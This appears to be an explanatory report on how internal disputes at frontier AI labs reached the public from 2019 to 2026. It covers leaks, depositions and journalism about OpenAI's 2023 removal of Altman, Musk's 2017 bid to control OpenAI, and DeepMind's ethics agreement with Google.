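# Press leaks of internal disputes at frontier AI labs, 2019 to 2026

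## What is a leak from an AI lab, and how does inside information reach the public?

A leak is a disclosure of inside information to outsiders without the company's permission. People often use the word more loosely, but an executive's approved briefing, a filing required by securities law and an exhibit unsealed by a judge are not leaks, even if they reveal the same facts. Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general AI models, and the best-known Western ones are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. No law requires them to publish their internal disputes, so between 2019 and 2026 outsiders learned about those disputes mostly from employees who talked to reporters, documents that someone passed on, and court files.

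OpenAI leaks often enough that its chief executive, Sam Altman, has joked about it. "OpenAI is not a good company at keeping secrets," he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in an interview covered in Futurism's *Star F\*ckers*. Fridman had been asking about Q*, a research project that outsiders knew almost nothing about except its name, and OpenAI had already refused to answer questions about it. Some people infer from frequent leaks that a lab could not hide a covert power grab, in which a few insiders secretly try to use its AI to gain control they are not entitled to. Others doubt it, since the leaks that reached the press provide little information about the secrets that were kept.

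### The five companies

Fights over control of a lab tend to begin with whoever can fire its chief executive. The number of staff roughly limits how many people could talk to the press.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. According to a post on its own forum, under the structure it adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation oversees the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and holds roughly $130 billion of its equity. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Microsoft, other investors and employees own most of the rest. The Foundation appoints the Group's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. An earlier board dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned within days. The company had over 3,000 staff in mid-2025 and presumably has more now.

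Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. It too is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, dates from 26 October. The headline of Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, puts founder control first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders hold a special Class F share and, together with the employees, can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that Anthropic set up to guard its mission. On his reading, the Trust takes over only once enough founders have left, so nobody could easily remove the chief executive, Dario Amodei, while the founders support him.

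Google DeepMind is a division of Google, which Alphabet owns. Its head, Demis Hassabis, answers to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai answers to Alphabet's board, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the shareholder votes that elect it.

Mark Zuckerberg's shares in Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, carry extra votes that give him a majority, so no board can remove him against his will.

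Elon Musk started xAI in 2023, and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in February 2026. *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) reported that SpaceX was days away from a stock-market listing in June 2026. Musk controls SpaceX, so his position there is also secure.

The headcounts for these four are rougher estimates. Anthropic and xAI each employ a few thousand people, and Google DeepMind employs several thousand. Meta employs tens of thousands, but only a fraction of them work on AI models.

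### The routes out

Most stories about the labs rely on sources whose names the reporter knows but does not publish. Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* drew on interviews with eight people familiar with Musk's 2018 break with OpenAI, and appeared five years after it. Anonymous testimony can establish that something happened and roughly how, provided the witnesses were there. It is least reliable on motive. The losers of a dispute have more reason to talk than the winners, and an executive can also brief a reporter anonymously with the company's approval, which makes an authorized disclosure look like a leak.

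A reporter checking such an account first asks how the source knows. Somebody who attended the meeting is a better source than somebody who heard about it afterward, so a careful reporter asks for details that only an attendee would have, such as who else was in the room, the exact wording of a message and what happened next. The reporter then looks for a second person who did not get the story from the first. This is hard in a company where employees communicate by group chat, because ten of them may all be repeating one post. Messages, calendar entries and contracts help to establish dates. An editor usually learns the source's name and considers the motive. Before publication, the reporter takes the claims to the company, which may deny them, correct them or decline to comment, though declining is almost no evidence of whether they are true.

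If leaked documents are genuine, they prove what people wrote and when. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, used a set of internal messages from Slack, the workplace chat program. Such messages do not prove what the same people said in person, and whoever copied them chose which ones to copy. Readers can interpret even a complete document differently. Hoffman and colleagues put "giant losses" in their headline about Anthropic's filing, while Mowshowitz read the same pages and called the company profitable. He said the $80 billion loss came from revaluing notes as the stock rose, and that cash flow in the first half of the year was positive $3.9 billion.

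Some insiders criticize their labs publicly under their own names. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices, and that several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. Insiders who give their names put their reputations at stake, and former colleagues can respond to them. People who leave may have a grievance or a cause to promote, but they may equally be holding back because they still own shares in the company or have signed an agreement to stay silent.

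Open letters spread the risk of speaking out across a group. In 2024, nine current and former OpenAI employees went to the New York Times together with complaints of recklessness and secrecy, as described in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. A long list of signatures is good evidence that many people share an opinion, but it does little to confirm factual claims. According to Curi, more than 1,000 people backed the 2026 "pacing the frontier" petition, and few of them can have witnessed anything the others had not.

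Signed accounts can also conflict. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) presents the letter the three then published alongside an internal memo and a public statement from OpenAI. Both sides knew what had happened and had a great deal to lose. A reader with only their statements can tell that the firings took place and that the reason is disputed, but little else.

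A complaint to a regulator, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), proves that somebody formally made an allegation, often with documents attached, but not that the allegation is true. The SEC can pay a whistleblower a share of large penalties, which gives people a reason to come forward but also to frame a grievance as a breach of securities law. Most complaints stay confidential unless the complainant or a lawyer gives a copy to the press.

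Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. It produces the strongest evidence of any route, because witnesses risk prosecution for lying and the company can't choose what it hands over. But it is slow, since someone has to sue first, and the questions are limited to the legal claims rather than everything the public wants to know. Lawyers on each side also file the exhibits that help their case, and a settlement can leave the rest sealed permanently.

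Books also arrive late, in their case because an author can spend years going back to sources. People speak more freely once they have left the lab and have less at stake, but by then their memories have faded or become fixed. A book also needs a storyline and a central character, which encourages the author to simplify people's motives.

Some leaks are accidental. A badly configured website may expose a draft, or an employee may send a file to the wrong address. Such material is appealing because no source has selected it to suit a motive, but a draft may describe a plan that the company later dropped. Guests at private meetings can also reveal what they hear. Altman met privately with software developers in London in May 2023, and a blog post describing the meeting appeared online and then disappeared. Kahn (2023), in *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout*, reported the post's main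 news, that a shortage of specialised chips was holding back OpenAI's plans.

A company may disclose information itself because it expects a leak. On 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had filed confidential papers for a stock-market listing, explaining, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* (Bonifacic, 2026) and *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (AsiaOne, 2026) both quote this explanation. The expectation of a leak determined the timing of the announcement, even though nobody leaked anything that day. Counting only leaks would therefore understate how hard it is for the company to keep this sort of secret.

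Official announcements are reliable on formal facts, because a false one can lead to lawsuits, but they present disputes from the company's side. While Musk was suing OpenAI, the company published a timeline, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, with entries on his 2017 demands for majority equity and absolute control. Even if every entry is accurate, the selection favors OpenAI.

### A worked example: Karen Hao's profile of OpenAI

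In February 2020 the journalist Karen Hao published a long profile of OpenAI in MIT Technology Review. It was an early look inside a company that had until then been friendly to the press. OpenAI had let her spend three days at its office. She also had internal documents and did nearly three dozen interviews with past and current employees, collaborators, friends of the company and other experts. Many of the insiders insisted on anonymity because they weren't authorized to speak or feared retaliation.

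Her central claim was that OpenAI's private conduct did not match what it professed in public. She called the company "obsessed with maintaining secrecy". *OpenAI Under Fire*, a newsletter digest of the piece, reported that OpenAI was keeping some projects quiet, making employees sign non-disclosure agreements and forbidding them to talk to the press. The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) quoted another detail, that employees' pay depended partly on how well they adhered to the company's charter.

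The AI researcher Subbarao Kambhampati said the article had the tone of a hit piece without a revelation to justify it. He had a point, since the profile exposed no single hidden event, and "obsessed" is a judgement that thirty interviews can support but not prove. The claims about non-disclosure agreements and press bans are stronger because they are specific, many employees could have confirmed or denied them, and they fit the insiders' reluctance to give their names.

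Retellings of Hao's profile were sloppier than the original. The Next Web attributed her findings to the three days she spent at the office and left out her interviews, which were the better evidence. *OpenAI Under Fire* dated Musk's departure from the board to the previous year, but he left in February 2018.

Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) described how OpenAI reacted internally to the profile. After publication, Altman emailed the staff that the article was bad for the company but not catastrophic. He accepted as fair the criticism that OpenAI's image no longer matched its reality, and proposed better messaging in response. He was most troubled that somebody had leaked internal documents, and he told the staff that an investigation was already under way. The email is good evidence for the profile's claim about secrecy, better than most of what the profile itself contained, but it took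 more than five years to become public.

### What secrecy looks like from the inside

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, described the company in a blog post under his own name in July 2025. According to Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos*, he said the company did nearly everything on Slack, and he remembered receiving about ten emails while there. OpenAI divides its Slack into separate workspaces with layers of permission, and engineers may not discuss their projects in detail with outsiders. Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI's Slack-driven evolution* also noted that revenue and spending rate were among the closely guarded numbers.

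Yet French-Owen regularly read company news in the press before anyone had announced it internally. Permissions limit how many people know something, but they don't stop any one of those people from calling a reporter, and the rest of the staff then learn the news when the public does. In the cases French-Owen describes, only some of the staff knew beforehand, and at least one of them, or of the outsiders they dealt with, talked.

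The staff grew from a little over 1,000 to more than 3,000 during his year there, and by the end he had been there longer than about 70 per cent of his colleagues. A company growing that fast has many employees whose loyalty nobody has tested, and many who know nothing about what happened before they arrived.

French-Owen's account has a favorable slant. He liked working at the lab and wrote that his colleagues cared about doing the right thing. He was also an engineer on a single product, Codex, so he can describe what an ordinary employee sees but not what the leadership kept to itself.

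### Measuring a leak

This report uses the following measures to compare cases. First-report lag is the time from an event inside a company to the first public report of it. Documentation lag is the time from the event to the publication of documents or sworn testimony that establish it. Completeness is how much of the event (who, what and why) a report got right, judged by later documents. A company's porousness is how quickly and completely its inside information becomes public.

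For Altman's email about the profile, the two lags are the same, about five years and three months, because Hao's book was both the first to report the email and the first to publish its text. The lag for Musk's exit depends on what one counts as the event. OpenAI announced his departure on 20 February 2018, so the departure itself has no lag, but the power struggle behind it went unreported until Semafor covered it five years later. That quarrel built up over months, so any starting date for it is partly a choice.

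Documentation lag also can be measured only if somebody wrote things down. In the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, the reporter Ronan Farrow described people inside OpenAI who felt that matters had been covered up or deliberately left undocumented. If they were right, discovery will never turn up the missing papers, and the documentation lag for those matters will never end. Events that nobody outside has heard of are a bigger problem for the measures, because they have no lag to record and are left out of any average.

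## How did OpenAI's board hide its plan to remove Sam Altman, and when did its reasons come out?

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and late on the following Tuesday it agreed to take him back. Almost nobody at the company expected the dismissal, though four directors had been discussing it in private for weeks. They gave the public a one-sentence explanation, and the rest of their reasons came out gradually over the next two and a half years, through reporters and a lawsuit about something else.

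The board had six members that autumn. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. The other three had no job at the company and were known as the independent directors. They were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever and the independent directors made up a majority of four.

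### The secret phase

Outsiders know about the preparations mainly because Elon Musk sued OpenAI over its conversion to a for-profit business. His lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in a pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025.

Sutskever said that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He objected to the word "planning" because, for most of that time, he thought too many directors were friendly with Altman for it to be feasible. That changed when several directors left in quick succession, for various reasons.

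Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), a report on his later appearance at the trial, makes it sound as if he spent all of that year collecting evidence for the board. According to the deposition, Sutskever first raised his concerns with the independent directors, and after some discussion one or all of them asked whether he had screenshots. He thought it was most likely D'Angelo who asked. So he was probably dissatisfied for a year or more but compiled the memo over a much shorter period.

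Toner's testimony fits this order of events. According to Fortune (2026), she traced the decision to a conversation in which Sutskever confided in her. He had had little contact with her or McCauley before then. In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that the board spoke with executives in October 2023 and that the directors were seriously discussing firing Altman by late that month.

Sutskever got most or all of his screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He testified at the trial that he had been discussing Altman's removal with her "for a long time". On the first page of the memo, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most of his examples were about management. One was that Altman had told Sutskever and another senior researcher conflicting things about how he would run the company. Another concerned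 what Altman had told Murati about a colleague's view of the safety review for GPT-4 Turbo, a new model. Sutskever believed the right response was to dismiss Altman.

Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors. He said that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." He sent it as a disappearing email because he was worried about a leak. Asked what he thought a leak would do, he cited only a "generalized concern". He also sent the directors a separate memo criticizing Brockman.

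Musk's lawyer described the memo that accused Altman of lying as 52 pages long, and Sutskever confirmed this under oath. Some accounts say about 70 pages, which probably includes the Brockman memo or other material. The page numbers that the lawyers read out support the lower figure, since the Altman memo's second page was numbered 529 and the highest number they mentioned was 570.

The disappearing email kept the memo about Altman from other employees, but a copy survived and became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. Sutskever's lawyers had a copy of the memo about Brockman. At the end of the deposition, Musk's side complained that they had never received the Brockman memo, and Sutskever's lawyer replied that they had not asked for it.

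### Who knew before 17 November

The four directors and Murati knew of the plan. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, later described how the directors voted by video call on Thursday 16 November and phoned Murati that night to ask her to become interim chief executive. Toner said in the 2024 podcast that they had told almost nobody in advance except their lawyers, whose number is unknown. Of the four directors and Murati, only Sutskever and Murati were among OpenAI's roughly 770 employees.

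A wider group knew about some of the incidents but apparently not about the plan. In the memo, Sutskever suggested that the directors talk to several colleagues who could describe what had happened. He didn't know of anyone who had done so, and he hadn't approached those colleagues himself. He said it hadn't occurred to him, though each conversation would have let one more person guess what was going on.

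The case against Altman therefore depended heavily on Murati. Sutskever had written that Altman was pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran before OpenAI, for similar behavior. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive. Murati had also told him that Brockman was "essentially fired" from the payments company Stripe, and he hadn't checked either claim. He admitted that he had only thought he knew what happened in the GPT-4 Turbo episode. He said the experience taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but denied having since learned facts that changed his view.

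The allegations may still be true, since Murati was present for many of the incidents and screenshots are better evidence than recollections. But when the same story appears in Sutskever's memo, the directors' statements and later press reports, a reader can't assume that three people witnessed it.

The plan stayed secret partly because the board didn't have to hide it for long. For most of that year, there was little to leak except one man's opinion of Altman, his boss, and his conversations with a colleague. The risk of a leak was greatest when a majority of the board was discussing a dismissal, which lasted only weeks. Everyone involved also had good reason to keep quiet, because they expected Altman to stop them if he found out.

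### One sentence, then a week of leaks

Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race when Sutskever told him on a video call that he was fired. Altman replied by asking how he could help. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* ("How did the CEO removed for 'lack of trust' return to the board?"), a 2026 article in the Chinese magazine China Entrepreneur, retells the scene from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*.

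OpenAI announced Altman's removal almost immediately. The board said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it but gave no examples, and the directors wouldn't give any to staff who demanded them over the weekend.

That evening Brockman, who had lost his seat as chairman and resigned from the company, posted a timeline. He wrote that Murati had found out about the removal the night before it happened, and the rest of the management team only afterward. This was roughly right about the decision, but it suggested that Murati had played no part in what led up to it. Brockman presumably didn't know that she had.

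By Saturday reporters had an internal message in which Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the dismissal was about a breakdown in communication, not malfeasance, finances or safety. Others offered more dramatic explanations. Reuters reported a letter from researchers about the Q* project. Some directors had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, and many commentators blamed the movement for the dismissal.

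On Monday 20 November, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's board had approached Dario Amodei of Anthropic about replacing Altman and merging the two companies. Sutskever later confirmed the substance of the report in a deposition. He recalled a call that weekend with Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and at least one other person from the company. He said Anthropic's people were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended "extremely briefly" after they began. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but he said the other directors were "a lot more supportive".

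The press reported the merger talks about two days after they happened, but sworn testimony didn't document them until nearly two years later. Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her, and he remembered her as the most supportive director. Mowshowitz notes in *The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony* that Toner has said this account is untrue.

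### The letter from the staff

On the same Monday, employees released a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman. More than 700 of the roughly 770 staff eventually signed, threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Murati was the first to sign, according to China Entrepreneur. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions.

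The letter deserves some weight because it came from people who worked under Altman, nearly all of whom preferred him to a board that wouldn't explain itself. They were also right in accusing the directors of having told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission, which must have seemed hard to believe. Sutskever confirmed in his deposition that Toner had said something to that effect, perhaps more directly.

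The letter is weak evidence about Altman's honesty, though. Most signers had never seen the memo or heard its allegations. Many held shares that would have become worthless if the company collapsed, and employees faced strong pressure to sign once most of their colleagues had. Murati and Sutskever knew the allegations. Their signatures show that by Monday they wanted him back, but don't show that they had stopped believing what they had told the board, and both later repeated much of it under oath.

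Sutskever said he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. He blamed the failure partly on a rushed process and an inexperienced board. Mowshowitz thinks the directors would have won if they had given their reasons from the start, and that Murati's refusal to back them in public was fatal. This is plausible but hard to test. Employees would still have had the shares and the Microsoft offer to consider, and some would have read a 52-page list of management grievances and wondered why anyone would fire a successful chief executive over it.

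### From the law firm's review to the deposition

Murati's role stayed hidden for less than four months. In early March 2024 the New York Times reported that she had raised concerns about Altman's management, which had reached the board. Her lawyer denied that she had approached the directors to get him fired, and Murati told staff that she had answered questions when directors came to her. These statements are consistent with each other and with later evidence that she gave Sutskever screenshots.

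The next day OpenAI announced the result of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. A committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had commissioned it. OpenAI published only a summary, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board and said his conduct did not require his removal. The summary also said the reasons for the dismissal did not include product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

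The summary helped end theories about a secret breakthrough or a financial scandal. It couldn't show whether Altman had misled anyone, because it contained none of the underlying evidence. "Did not require his removal" is also a low standard for a chief executive. The reviewers accepted that the old board had acted within its discretion, which means a reasonable board might have either fired him or kept him.

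In a May 2024 podcast, Toner became the first director to give a detailed account under her own name. She said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that two executives had given it screenshots and descriptions of Altman's behavior. She didn't name the executives, though the earlier Times report had made one of them easy to guess. Taylor responded by pointing to the WilmerHale review and said he was disappointed that she was still going over these events.

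In March 2025, an extract from Hagey's book about Altman added specific incidents, several of which appear in a newsletter summary, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found out that the committee had approved only one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Directors were surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. He said he didn't benefit from it.

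These incidents complicate the claim that safety had nothing to do with the firing. The directors complained that they couldn't trust what Altman told them about safety procedures, not that GPT-4 was too dangerous to release. A board that can't trust such information has difficulty overseeing safety. Lightcap's message and the WilmerHale summary were accurate in a narrow sense but left out this problem.

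Other reporters published more details that spring. By June, Fortune (2025) had listed Murati and Sutskever among the executives who questioned whether Altman was suitable for the job, citing an article by Hao in The Atlantic. The same piece wrongly mentions Altman's "brief stint at Microsoft". Microsoft had announced that it would hire him, but he returned to OpenAI instead.

Sutskever's deposition provided a check on some of this reporting, because Musk's lawyers brought Hagey's article. Sutskever hadn't spoken to Hagey and didn't know who her anonymous sources were, but he confirmed that he had been waiting for the board's makeup to change before moving against Altman. He rejected her claim that he had expected employees to cheer.

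The transcript became public about a month after the deposition. It showed who wrote the memo, who supplied the evidence, who received it and how they kept it from Altman. It also undermined the story that effective altruists had organized his removal, since the complaints came from Sutskever and Murati. But the independent directors had asked for the evidence, and they cast three of the four votes to remove him.

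Some retellings went further than the testimony. Sun (2025), in *Ilya's 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details*, wrote that the board had "seriously discussed" merging with Anthropic, although the witness had described brief talks that did not lead to a merger.

### The New Yorker investigation

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman in the New Yorker. They had spoken with more than 100 people close to Altman, and with him more than a dozen times. They also had Sutskever's memos, which readers had known only from press descriptions and passages lawyers read into the record. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) noted that the documents included material Amodei had compiled from his time at OpenAI.

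People in Silicon Valley had spent more than two years asking "What did Ilya see?" Marantz answered in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that "there is not one smoking gun". He said an accumulation of smaller incidents had convinced Sutskever and others that they couldn't entrust Altman with such a powerful technology. Some of the incidents were trivial. For example, colleagues recalled that Altman claimed to be a champion table tennis player but turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said he was probably joking.

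Critics inside OpenAI alleged that its leaders had once considered a plan to sell artificial general intelligence, AI able to do any intellectual work a person can, to the highest bidder among governments, with China, Russia and the United States competing for it. Some staff threatened to quit. OpenAI replied that this was one of many ideas it had considered for a time, and nothing came of it. Farrow said that earlier reporters had not covered the episode extensively, so the dispute had stayed largely out of public view for years.

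Most of the people Farrow and Marantz interviewed said they couldn't rely on what Altman told them. Such wide agreement is much harder to dismiss than one resentful colleague's complaint. But these aren't a hundred independent observations, because Farrow says people who had dealt with Altman talked constantly about whether he was honest, and a reputation of this kind can influence how the next person interprets a misunderstanding.

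Some interviewees called Altman a sociopath, others saw dysfunctional management, and his defenders rejected both descriptions. Farrow leaned toward a milder reading. He said that Altman had talked about being a people pleaser, acknowledged that this had caused problems and claimed to have changed. Joshua Achiam, who worked under Altman as OpenAI's head of mission alignment, had earlier defended him more fully, predicting that history would find him "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most".

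### The trial

A month later the main participants testified in *Musk v. Altman*, in a federal court in Oakland, California. Musk had sued over OpenAI's abandonment of its nonprofit origins. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay $150 billion in damages to the nonprofit, and he wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their posts. His lawyers brought up the events of November 2023 to argue that Altman couldn't be trusted.

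Murati's evidence mattered most because so much of the memo had come from her. In recorded testimony shown to jurors on 6 May, she said her concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also said he had at times deceived her. Her testimony gave the public a sworn, firsthand account of what it had previously heard mostly through Sutskever.

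In *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, Field argued that Murati's documents mostly made her own story more confusing. She had provided evidence against Altman, agreed to replace him, and then headed the signatures calling for his return. She may have reversed course because she feared the company would fall apart, without changing her mind about him, but that is a guess.

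Toner testified by video that there had been "no one single cause" for Altman's removal. The directors had worried about his honesty and his resistance to their oversight. Robertson and Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, noted that she had given some of these reasons in the 2024 podcast, so the main difference at the trial was that she was under oath. McCauley, who had served on the board since 2018, said that Altman's conduct had encouraged a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*). She seemed nervous and at times spoke haltingly, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

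Sutskever appeared in person on 11 May and stood by the memo. He said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building safe AI. He also disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, which gave him a large financial reason not to damage the company and makes his criticism of Altman more credible. But he had since founded a competing AI company, and he had a reputation to protect after the failed attempt to remove Altman.

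The next day, Altman said the firing had left him angry and hurt, and called it "an incredible betrayal", California Insider reported. He added that he could have had an easier and more lucrative life at Microsoft. According to Tech Brew, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him whether he was completely trustworthy and tried to bring up the New Yorker article.

Misunderstandings could explain some of the incidents in the memo. In a fast-growing company, two executives can leave separate meetings with incompatible ideas of what their boss promised, and this happens more often when the boss dislikes confrontation. The GPT-4 approvals are harder to explain this way, because Altman gave the board a specific number that was wrong. Even then, an outsider would need to know what he believed at the time to call it a lie.

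By this stage, journalists had begun to confuse the different disclosures. California Insider wrote that the directors had cited a "consistent pattern of lying" when they fired Altman, but the directors had not said this in public. Sutskever had used those words in a private memo, and the public did not read them until two years later. A reader who relied on that article would think that OpenAI's employees had known about the accusation when they signed their letter.

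The jury decided that Musk had brought his claims too late, so it didn't rule on whether Altman had been honest with the board or on any of the accusations in the memo.

Toner, McCauley, Murati and Sutskever all later described a problem with Altman's candor, which is the reason the board gave on the first day. Nothing in their testimony supports the theories about a secret breakthrough. But the board's original sentence included no evidence that would let employees judge whether the directors were right.

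Five insiders and their lawyers kept the plan secret until they were ready to act, and the dismissal became public within about half an hour of Altman hearing of it. Sutskever's sworn account came just under two years later, and the testimony of Murati, Toner and McCauley came after about two and a half years. The four might never have testified without Musk's lawsuit.

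## How long did other fights over who controls a lab stay hidden?

Altman's dismissal was a side issue in Musk's lawsuit, which mainly concerned OpenAI's early years and its turn toward profit. Musk had tried to take charge of the company in those years, and the press didn't find out for more than five years. DeepMind's managers negotiated for independence from Google for about as long before a newspaper reported the talks. The press reported the quarrel that led to Anthropic within months, but only in outline.

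### Musk's bid for OpenAI

In early 2017, OpenAI's leaders realized they would need billions of dollars for computing power, more than they expected to raise as a nonprofit. That summer, Musk, the co-chair and a major donor, agreed that they should set up a for-profit company. They then spent about six weeks arguing over who would control it.

The messages that OpenAI published in December 2024 show how the argument went. On 4 September 2017 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and the company, told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60 per cent. About a week later, Musk proposed a board with four directors appointed by his group of investors and three seats for Brockman, Sutskever and Altman. On 15 September Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., which was to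 become the new business.

Five days later, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that this structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence. They also had doubts about Altman and asked him why he cared so much about the title of chief executive. Musk answered nine minutes later that he'd had enough and discussions were over. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". According to OpenAI, he wanted to make it part of his car company, Tesla. He left OpenAI's board that February.

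At least seven people knew about some of this. Musk, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Zilis and at least one person whose name OpenAI blacked out were on the emails. Birchall knew about the new corporation. OpenAI had 55 staff in July 2017, and more people may have known by the winter, since Semafor reported that others at the company also opposed a takeover by Musk.

Musk and OpenAI told the public that he was leaving because Tesla's work on AI created a conflict of interest. This was partly true, as Tesla had already hired away Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's best researchers. But Semafor's sources said that few people at OpenAI believed it was the real reason, even after Musk gave a farewell speech about it. The rest of the story still took five years to come out. A reporter can't do much with a suspicion unless someone who took part in the negotiations is willing to talk. In February 2019,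 Musk tweeted that he had disagreed with some of what OpenAI's team wanted to do, but he didn't mention that he had wanted to run OpenAI.

Semafor's story appeared on 24 March 2023, five and a half years after the argument over control and five years and one month after Musk left. By then he and OpenAI were openly hostile. ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, and Musk had cut off its access to Twitter's data, attacked it in tweets and formed xAI to compete with it. Semafor's account flatters Altman, so some of its sources were probably on Altman's side.

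Semafor's account was right about the main events. Musk thought OpenAI had fallen behind Google, offered to run it himself, was refused, left, and then stopped funding it. But Semafor placed the bid in early 2018, when the worst of the fight over control had already happened in September 2017. It also left out the for-profit negotiations and the fact that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had also wanted a for-profit company.

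The article also put Musk's donations at $100 million. He had tweeted roughly that figure nine days earlier, which may be the source. In 2026 he said under oath that the total was about $38 million (Tolomia, 2026, *Sam Altman beat Elon Musk in the AI world's biggest courtroom battle*).

The documents came out because of Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI published a first batch of emails in March 2024, days after he sued, and his lawyers filed more that November. OpenAI published a longer collection in December. The documents therefore became public between six and a half and seven and a quarter years after the dispute, depending on which batch one counts.

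Musk's written offer was milder than the "absolute control" in OpenAI's timeline. OpenAI's commentary on its collection quotes him as writing that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" and leaves out the words that follow, "but this will change quickly". In the same email he predicted that the board would grow to 16 people, leaving him with about 25 per cent of the influence. Brockman and Sutskever didn't believe that he would give up control, and they may well have been right. OpenAI printed the full email below its summary.

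The 2026 trial added diary entries and text messages, as described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Altman also testified that Musk, when asked what would happen to his control of the company after his death, suggested that it pass to his children. Altman is Musk's rival and was recalling a conversation more than eight years old, so his testimony is weaker evidence than the emails, though it fits with them.

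### DeepMind's talks with Google

In their email to Musk, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founders had a similar worry about Google, and had been trying to limit its power over the technology since before it bought DeepMind in 2014.

Their first attempt was an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" that DeepMind and Google signed in the year before the sale, The Economist's magazine 1843 reported in March 2019. According to 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*, the agreement barred Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own and gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. The board's members were secret, but all three founders were rumored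 to be on it.

Reporters had known since Google bought DeepMind that it had promised the lab some kind of ethics board, but they took about five years to find out about the contract behind it. According to Futurism, the magazine 1843 granted some of its sources anonymity because they had signed non-disclosure agreements.

One person familiar with the deal claimed that this contract gave DeepMind solid legal protection. There is good reason to doubt this, because DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a new legal structure, which they wouldn't have needed if they had trusted the contract.

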